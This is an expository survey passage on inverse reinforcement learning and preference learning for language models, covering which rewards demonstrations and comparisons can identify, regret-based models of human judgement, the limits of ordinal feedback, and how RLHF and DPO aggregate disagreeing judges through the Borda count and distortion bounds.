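Skalse and colleagues first consider an optimal demonstrator who uses all the best actions when several are equally good. This assumption rules out the zero reward unless the demonstrator tries every action in every situation. The data then fit exactly those rewards that have the same optimal actions as the true one. A reward r′ is one of these if there is a function Ψ for which the expected value of r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for each optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for all the others. There are many such rewards, because a suboptimal action could be slightly or disastrously worse than an optimal one. In situations the demonstrator never visits, even the optimal actions may differ.

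A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and these help the learner. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator's policy then satisfies

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

The demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequencies of its mistakes determine how much worse each action is. However, the equation contains only differences between the values of actions in the same situation. Potential shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action, which leaves those differences unchanged. The demonstrator's behaviour also stays the same if we raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing the expected reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and this redistribution between outcomes account for all the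 ambiguity, both for this demonstrator and for the maximum-entropy version.

Comparisons determine more. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in return gives

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of preferring A. In the cup-carrying example with β = 1, the probabilities of 0.731 (steady over hurried) and 0.881 (steady over a spill) imply differences in return of 1 and 2. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state the general result. If judges see everything that happens and the learner knows β, the comparison probabilities determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. The constant raises the expected return of all policies equally, so the comparisons also determine the optimal policy. An unknown β would leave the scale of the returns open as well, but this doesn't affect the optimal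 policy either.

Language-model developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, which leaves an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. These constants are harmless because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

Comparisons of complete trajectories still don't fully determine how a return divides into rewards for individual steps. The table summarises the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, who assume that the learner knows the discount factor.

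| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Yes |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting situations, and rewards for steps the system can never reach | Yes |
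| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |

The last row differs because judges who never err don't reveal how strong their preferences are.

Under these models, Boltzmann comparisons are less ambiguous than demonstrations. Someone who knew all the comparison probabilities could calculate which trajectories a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would produce, but no one could calculate the comparison probabilities from the demonstrations alone. With unlimited comparisons, demonstrations would therefore add no information about the reward, though they could still help a policy explore, as in the Atari experiments.

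### Reusing a reward in a changed environment

The main reason for learning a reward was that it might transfer to new situations, and the remaining ambiguity matters most there. Suppose a demonstrator hurries across a dry floor with a full cup and spills it 10% of the time. The true reward is +1 for arriving with a full cup and −4 for a spill, so hurrying is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. The demonstrator prefers this to waiting, which is worth 0. A learned reward of 0 for a full cup and +5 for a spill also makes hurrying worth 0.5, so it fits the demonstrations equally well.

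On a wet floor, hurrying causes a spill half the time. Its expected reward is −1.5 under the true reward and +2.5 under the learned one, so a robot with the learned reward would hurry when it should wait. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. We can choose any expected rewards for these actions in the new environment, and some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly will produce them.

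The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome of a step. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, redistribution between outcomes is impossible, but potential shaping can still cause problems. In the shaped example above, the robot gets 1.5 for going through the hall door. In another building, where that door leads back to the kitchen, the robot can collect 1.5 repeatedly without ever delivering the cup. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares these methods with economists' models of choice over time, gives the formula for an estimator whose result differs from the true reward by such a shaping term, with the value of each situation as its potential.

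One remedy is to observe the demonstrator in several environments. If a and b are the rewards for a full cup and a spill, demonstrations on the dry floor imply 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.5, and demonstrations on the wet floor imply 0.5a + 0.5b = −1.5. The only solution is a = 1 and b = −4. Comparisons of outcomes would also work. Under the true reward and with β = 1, a judge has a 99.3% chance of preferring a clip of hurrying without a spill to one with a spill, so comparisons rule out the reward of +5 for spilling. But neither remedy determines the reward for steps that were impossible in every environment where the learner has data.

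### Separating goals from mistakes

These theorems all assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour can determine without this knowledge. They define a planner as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R), so a person's planner includes all their biases and limitations. Even a learner that knows the person's whole policy π still has to find the right pair of planner and reward among all those with p(R) = π.

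Any reward can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and return π. The table shows several of these pairs for a person who often misses the bus.

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person has no goals |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
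| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they least want |
| Ordinary human planning, with its flaws | Positive for catching the bus | The person wants to catch the bus but plans badly |
| Ordinary planning applied to the negative of the reward | Negative for catching the bus | The person wants to miss the bus but acts like a bad planner who wants to catch it |

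All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help us tell them apart. Comparisons have the same problem. A judge with β = 1 and returns of 2 and 1 gives the same answers as one with β = −1 and returns of −2 and −1. We rule out the second judge only because we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a pair compatible with π needs only a few more instructions to compute π and build any of the first three pairs in the table, so none of those three can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of a realistic planner and reward also takes only a few instructions.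 But a realistic account of human planning has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic pair is probably far from the simplest.

One objection is that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain observations by combining laws with initial conditions, and they could always find a degenerate combination that fits, yet preferring simple explanations seems to work well in physics. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour represents their actual goals and biases. In that case the realistic pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

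This objection weakens the conjecture, but a tie still doesn't favour the realistic pair. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, also points out a difference from physics. We can use either of two theories that make identical predictions for ever, but two sets of preferences that predict identical behaviour can still differ in what a machine should do for the person, such as whether to hold the bus or send it away. A simplicity prior might favour the realistic pair over its reversal. If the reversal needs ten extra bits, a standard prior makes it about a thousand times less probable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and observing behaviour could not correct a prior that favoured the wrong pair.

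A second objection is that people work out each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine needs some too. They cite one method as a promising start. It begins with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

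Irrationality can even help a learner that models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people are irrational carries extra information about their reward, and that wrongly assuming they are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is a simple example, since how often it makes each mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses.

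Economists have a related problem, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as rewards. Someone who leaves early for the bus may hate being late, or may believe that buses often come early. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that, without further restrictions, behaviour cannot identify a person's reward, beliefs and discount factor together. Researchers can infer beliefs when they know the reward, such as a serving player's reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Preference learning tries to infer the reward, so it has to make assumptions about the person's beliefs and planning instead.

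### Judging clips by regret

We can't avoid making some assumption about how people choose, so it matters which one we make. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenge the assumption that people compare clips by their summed rewards. In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape reduces the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

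Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones available:

regret(A) = Σ_A [V(s) − Q(s, a)],

where V(s) is the best expected return from situation s and the sum runs over the steps of the clip. The probability of preferring A to B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). Contrastive preference learning, described in the previous section, makes the same assumption.

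If people prefer clips with less regret, unlimited comparisons of all clips of a fixed length determine the set of optimal policies, even if the judges never err. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the top-ranked clips contain all the optimal actions and no others.

Summed rewards don't offer the same guarantee. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so no comparison changes. The constant is harmless when all attempts last equally long. But if a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 turns this into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about clips avoids this problem because it includes comparisons between clips of different lengths. Most practical systems don't make such comparisons, which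 may be one reason Christiano and colleagues, among others, used tasks of fixed length. Single-step clips also contain no information about the discount.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The workers first learned the rules, including +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and a small penalty for each move. Excluding workers who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer the person gave. Both models predicted individual answers rather poorly, but the regret model improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as summed rewards did.

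The difference also affected the policies. When the researchers split the data into sets of about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. Still, this was one small task, and the workers knew its rules. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know well. It is also harder to fit, because V and Q have to be updated whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues used approximations of both.

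The wet-floor problem also returns when people judge by regret. Hurrying with a spill and hurrying without one are the same decision with different luck, so they have the same regret. A judge who follows this model is therefore indifferent between them. Skalse and colleagues' analysis implies the same, because potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes both leave Q − V unchanged. Comparisons by regret can thus determine the best policy for the current environment but not how bad a spill is. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface, so designers who plan to reuse a reward in another environment may do better to ask about outcomes.

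### Demonstrators who are imperfect or still learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about demonstrators, only that each one's return falls short of the best possible by no more than some limit. Each limit defines a feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the demonstrator's shortfall stays within that limit. The learner keeps the rewards that are in every demonstrator's set.

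Under this approach, even poor demonstrators can together determine the whole ordering of returns. Suppose that steady, hurried and spill have returns of 2, 1 and 0 in some order. One demonstrator always hurries, and we know that they fall short of the maximum return by at most 1. This rules out the two orderings in which hurried has a return of 0. Another demonstrator carries the cup steadily 60% of the time and spills it 40% of the time, and we know that they fall short by at most 0.8, so their average return is at least 1.2. Of the four remaining orderings, only the true one, in which steady has a return of 2, hurried 1 and spill 0, gives an average that high.

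Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the demonstrators to cover enough different behaviour and the limits to be close to the actual shortfalls. If we allowed the second demonstrator a shortfall of 1.2, an ordering in which spilling is best would also fit. A limit that is too low is worse, because it can exclude the true reward. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since nobody can infer them from the behaviour itself.

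Even in the best case, the method recovers only the set of rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator's behaviour. That set always includes a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, so the learner needs another rule for choosing a useful reward from the set. The advantage over fitting a single reward is that each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount, however small the guaranteed error of their own method becomes.

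A demonstrator may also be learning what they like, as when someone tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that sees the learner's choices but not the rewards. It first assumes only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, approaches zero. The program can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's most recent choice was the best one. For a repeated choice among fixed options, the program's total loss is at most one more than the learner's. However, no method is guaranteed to recover the reward itself. A viewer who now watches only thrillers would make the same choices whether they found comedies almost as good or unbearable.

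The program can learn more about the rewards if the learner's choices gradually become Boltzmann-rational with a β that the program knows. The viewer then still watches comedies occasionally, at a rate that depends on how much they enjoy them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the program can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from the share of times the viewer has chosen each option. The early choices distort these shares, but less and less as the record grows. As with the demonstrators of Skalse and colleagues, the program can learn the value of the less preferred options only because the viewer still sometimes chooses them.

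## What is lost when judges say which is better but not by how much?

A program can infer how much someone likes comedies from how often they choose one, but only if it has data on many of their choices. Datasets for training language models rarely contain repeated choices, so they show which response won but not by how much. Even knowing which response won on every prompt might not settle which of two models is better.

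### Trade-offs between prompts

Suppose two developers must each choose between the same two models. Model 1 gives the correct dose of a medicine where model 2 gives a dangerous one, but model 2 writes a better cover letter. One developer runs a health service and the other runs a careers website, where hardly anyone asks about medicines.

| Developer | Gain from model 1's answer about the dose | Gain from model 2's cover letter | Better model overall |
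|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Careers website | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer the correct dose and the better letter, so they answer every comparison the same way. A training method that uses only their answers has to pick the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this argument to prove that no algorithm limited to ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred of the available models. Collecting more comparisons or switching from RLHF to DPO doesn't remove this limit.

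The problem would disappear if one model could have both improvements, but often it can't, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move and the network has limited capacity. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% ended up with a higher loss than they started with. DPO was trading some prompts against others without any information about which mattered more.

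More detailed ordinal questions solve only part of this problem. People who give separate preferences on speed and hygiene, as in Freeform Preference Learning, still don't tell the program how much speed they would give up for better hygiene.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for willingness to pay, the most a labeller would spend to replace the worse response with the better one. Economists have long used this question to measure how much people value goods. If an extra dollar always matters equally to the labeller, a $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements. Marks out of five are less suitable because a 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a 1.

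If w is the amount a labeller states, their version of DPO minimises

( λ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − λ log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − w )².

Identity preference optimisation has the same form, with a constant in place of w. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the corresponding version of RLHF always finds the most preferred model if the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of responses to every prompt.

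Five labellers made over 25,000 of these judgements. They reported that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. One labeller put a value of 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer to a question about data structures. A slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13.

The payments were hypothetical, so labellers lost nothing by exaggerating. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly, but it isn't clear that this holds for answers to somebody else's questions. When several labellers judged the same small set of comparisons, they agreed about 67% of the time.

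A model could still learn from the stated amounts. A model trained on them predicted the amounts in held-out judgements with 55.92% less squared error than a DPO model trained only on which response won. This comparison favours the cardinal method, because the DPO model was not trained on the scale it had to predict.

A better test is whether training on the amounts produces models that people prefer. Whitfill and Slocum first used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. Over 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Training on amounts was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with ties counted as right for both.

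The cardinal method achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO in a simulation where a reward model supplied exact differences in quality. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Human estimates of how much better one response is are much noisier than these simulated differences, and using them brought a smaller benefit. The table shows the results of training a version of Mistral 7B on the human data.

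| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses | 3.8% | 5.9% |

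Neither method did much better than chance on the unweighted measure. Training on amounts made the model succeed more on substance and less on style, as one would hope if it had learned what mattered to people. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depended heavily on the KL penalty. With λ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the two methods scored 47.2% and 75.6% on the measure weighted by amount.

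### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion by treating training as an election. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of strategies before preference training, such as answering directly or checking every step. Training teaches it which strategy to use for which queries. The model can't tell some queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy, or the same random mix of strategies, for every query in such a group. The queries in the group are the voters, and the strategies are the candidates.

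The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. The utilities in the following table give the same Borda scores as an example in the paper, and their totals are consistent with that example.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
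| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A wins the election, although C has the highest total. C is a compromise that never comes first but always does reasonably well. If C's utilities were instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, its total would be only 1.4 and A would be the best choice. Every ranking would stay the same, so no ordinal method can distinguish the two cases.

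Distortion measures the loss from this ambiguity. It is the best achievable utility divided by the utility of the method's choice, in the worst case that fits the ordinal data. If only these two cases were possible, always choosing A would have a distortion of 2.3/2 = 1.15, and always choosing C would have one of 2/1.4 = 1.43. A model that could distinguish query 3 from the others in advance would avoid the problem by using B for query 3 and A for the rest, for a total utility of 3.

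With more strategies, the loss can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with m strategies and any training method, some utilities lead to a distortion of at least order √m. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited, error-free and collected during training.

Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the model can't tell the queries apart. The queries fall into ten equal groups, each of which ranks a different strategy first. Whatever the training method, the model uses at least one of these ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. The rankings are compatible with the following utilities.

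- Queries that rank this neglected strategy first get 1 from it and 0 from every other strategy.
- All other queries get 0.01 from every strategy, apart from tiny differences that produce their rankings.

Always using the neglected strategy would yield 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 on average. The trained model gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. With m strategies and √m groups, the same construction gives a ratio of about √m/2.

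The theorem assumes far more queries than strategies or internal categories for sorting queries, which seems realistic for a language model. It also allows for the worst possible utilities for the chosen method, so we can't use it to estimate how much utility preference training usually loses.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning especially suffers. Backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or redo a step, wastes time on most easy problems but prevents mistakes on hard ones, so it may be a compromise like C. To test whether judges dislike it, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't, using questions from the MATH and LiveBench collections. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model, judged the pairs.

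With standard labelling instructions, the judge preferred the direct answer for 78% of the MATH questions and 52% of the LiveBench questions (against 41% for backtracking). With a brief instruction to pick the better solution, the figures rose to 94% and 70%. These pairs matched the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking one. When the pairs instead used the shortest answer of each kind, the judge still preferred the direct one in 56% to 78% of cases, so length was only part of the reason.

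The result fits the theory, but human judges may have different preferences. The researchers also excluded wrong answers, which removed the cases where backtracking had determined whether the answer was correct. A judge who saw a careful correct answer next to a hasty wrong one would presumably choose the careful one. The test is evidence of a bias against visible checking, but it doesn't establish that training on a full set of comparisons would suppress such checking.

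### Disagreement and the Borda count

Disagreement between people creates the same problem in the more familiar form of an election, with judges as voters and responses as candidates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects judgements but is missing from the training data, such as who the judge was. They show that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count.

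In this setting, a response's Borda count is the probability that a random judge prefers it to a random alternative. Let μ(y′) be the probability that the dataset uses y′ as the alternative, and p(y ≻ y′) the share of answers that favour y over y′. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, the gradient for r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ μ(y′) p(y ≻ y′) = Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The left side is the Borda count, and the right side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda count has the higher reward. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

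*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The reward model therefore favours red, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

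Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are properties that a fair rule should have. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option ranks higher. But it fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists. In the colour example, that ranking would be blue, red, green.

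Failing this axiom doesn't always reduce people's total utility. If the three people who chose blue only slightly prefer it to red, and the other two can't stand blue, red is the better choice. Conversely, strategy A beats both B and C on two of the three queries but has a lower total than C.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend reward models against the charge that they ignore majorities. They point out that in practice only one person usually labels each pair. A reward model fitted to such data gives the highest score to a response that wins all its comparisons, if there is one. If several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing their answers with the majority's choice.

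When each pair gets only one label, however, the recorded winner may not be the population's majority choice. Suppose a randomly chosen person from the colour example judges each pair. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and red wins both with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so no colour wins both. Blue would win every time if the majority's answer were used for each pair.

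Majorities can also form cycles of this kind, and then no reward can match every majority preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. A cycle among mediocre responses is harmless if another response beats them all, but a cycle among the best responses leaves no majority winner.

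As in the earlier example of lukewarm coffee, the Borda count can also favour a compromise that reduces average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equal-sized groups who judge the length of summaries, with β = 1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
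| Reward for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries win slightly more comparisons, so DPO and RLHF favour them, although their average reward is the lowest. This happens because the logistic function flattens as the reward difference grows. A difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better summary from 0.5 to 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to 0.95, so a preference three times as strong has only about twice the effect on the results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency towards compromise may partly explain why some language models seem so bland, which people usually attribute to safety training.

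The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the judges saw. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the alternatives reverses the order of the other two. To check how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards for groups of respondents from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of the answers for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136.

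### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case loss when judges disagree. Each judge has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. Distortion now compares the highest possible average utility with the average utility of the trained policy. If each judge makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

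(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance that a judge picks utility 1 over utility 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

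More reliable judges make the problem worse. When β is small, the probability of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to its advantage, so counting votes is nearly the same as adding up utilities. But when β is large, judges with moderate and strong preferences both choose their favourite almost every time.

To prove the lower limit, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose best response can't be identified from its votes. With β = 5, for example, a minority of 2.47% could get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from all others. Everyone else gets 0 from that response and 0.01 from each of the others. Votes split equally between every pair of responses, so no method can identify the minority's favourite. Its average utility is 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.53.

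These limits don't depend on the number of responses, m, whereas without noise even the best randomised voting rule has a distortion of at least order √m. Assuming that people choose noisily in a known way therefore removes much of the worst-case distortion, but not all of it.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lowest distortion in the table. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy with much lower average utility could not win that often against it.

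RLHF can do far worse when there is a KL limit. Suppose that most comparisons in the dataset involve a popular response c, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. The reward model then fits the comparisons with c but may fit the rare comparisons between two other responses, a and b, so poorly that it ranks b above a, even if a is much more useful on average. Since the KL limit keeps the policy away from c, training moves it towards b instead. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion here can grow exponentially with β. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

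A high average can also hide a group that the model serves badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore studies distortion for separate groups.

### Knowing who answered

Part of the loss comes from discarding information about the judges. Shirali and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't determine which response has the higher average reward.

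- In one, everyone gets 0.345 more reward from A than from B.
- In the other, 80% get 1 more from A and 20% get 6 more from B.

In both populations, 58.5% of answers favour A. But in the population with two groups, B is better by 0.4 on average, because 20% prefer B by 6 and the other 80% prefer A by 1 (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4).

Asking each person twice can distinguish the uniform population from the divided one. If a person's errors are independent, both answers favour A 34.3% of the time in the uniform population and 42.8% of the time in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct DPO. Their method needs pairs of comparisons by the same person, which can be about different prompts, to estimate how much rewards vary between people. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy from the compromise towards the responses with the highest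 average reward.

If one judge from each group labels every pair, a method can find the best policy exactly. It uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone prefers A rather than that everyone prefers B are

Π σ(Δ_u) / Π σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ Δ_u),

where Δ_u is how much more group u values A than B (again with β = 1). The sum is what we need for the average. In the example of the summaries, all three judges choose the long summary over the medium one 6.9% of the time and the medium over the long one 2.5% of the time. The unanimous answers therefore correctly favour the long summary by e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, although medium wins slightly more of the individual votes.

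But this discards the other 90.6% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-like loss that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores avoids discarding these comparisons, but requires more computing and storage.

The unanimous method was tested by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, against 89.6% with ordinary training. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. Unanimous labels would have cost more to collect from real people, because the simulation kept asking all three groups about each pair until they agreed.

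Even with perfect information about the groups, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Shirali and colleagues use the average reward but note that a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

### Can noise reveal strength?

The main objection to the ordinal impossibility results is that real judges make mistakes, while Whitfill and Slocum's theorem and Zhao and colleagues' √m bound assume perfectly consistent answers. Mistakes can reveal how strong a preference is, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, found that comparisons can be enough to learn the best policy if the learner knows how choice probabilities depend on rewards.

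The form of this dependence matters. The usual Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to exp(βu), where u is the response's utility. Another version makes the probability proportional to u itself. The table compares the two versions on two queries, with β = 5 in the exponential one.

| Query | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A, exponential version | Chance of choosing A, linear version |
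|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.9 |
| Unimportant | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.9 |

A learner can infer differences in utility from the exponential version, and so compare what is at stake on different queries, but it can infer only ratios from the linear version, which makes the two queries look the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that under the linear version, distortion can grow in proportion to m, even if the learner knows the exact choice probabilities. This bound is larger than √m because they no longer require the utilities of all strategies on a query to add up to 1, so some queries can matter much more than others.

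Nobody knows which version, if either, describes people's judgements of language-model responses. Whitfill and Slocum give a reason to doubt the exponential version. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical one with it, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. People choose the better response nearly equally often in both cases, though far more is at stake in the medical one. How often judges err depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters.

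They also report that the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This argument is weaker because the model describes how a judge's answers vary on a single pair, not how differences in quality vary across a dataset.

A related difficulty arises if β varies between prompts, because a prompt on which judges are careful then looks like one on which they have strong preferences. Likewise, if one judge reads every response closely and another skims, assuming the same β for both makes the careful judge's preferences look stronger.

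Developers can avoid relying on noise by asking for a small amount of cardinal information. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant for any number of candidates, m, using only on the order of log² m cardinal questions. If every voter had to answer that many, the total could still be large, because the voters in their analogy are queries, and there are a great many of them.

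Suitable cardinal questions could simply ask judges to flag especially bad responses or to say how much better one response is than another. Judges could also call a tie unless one response is much better, but this works only where a coarse idea of success is enough. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design questions whose answers reflect true utility.

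## What happens when judges err or cannot see everything?

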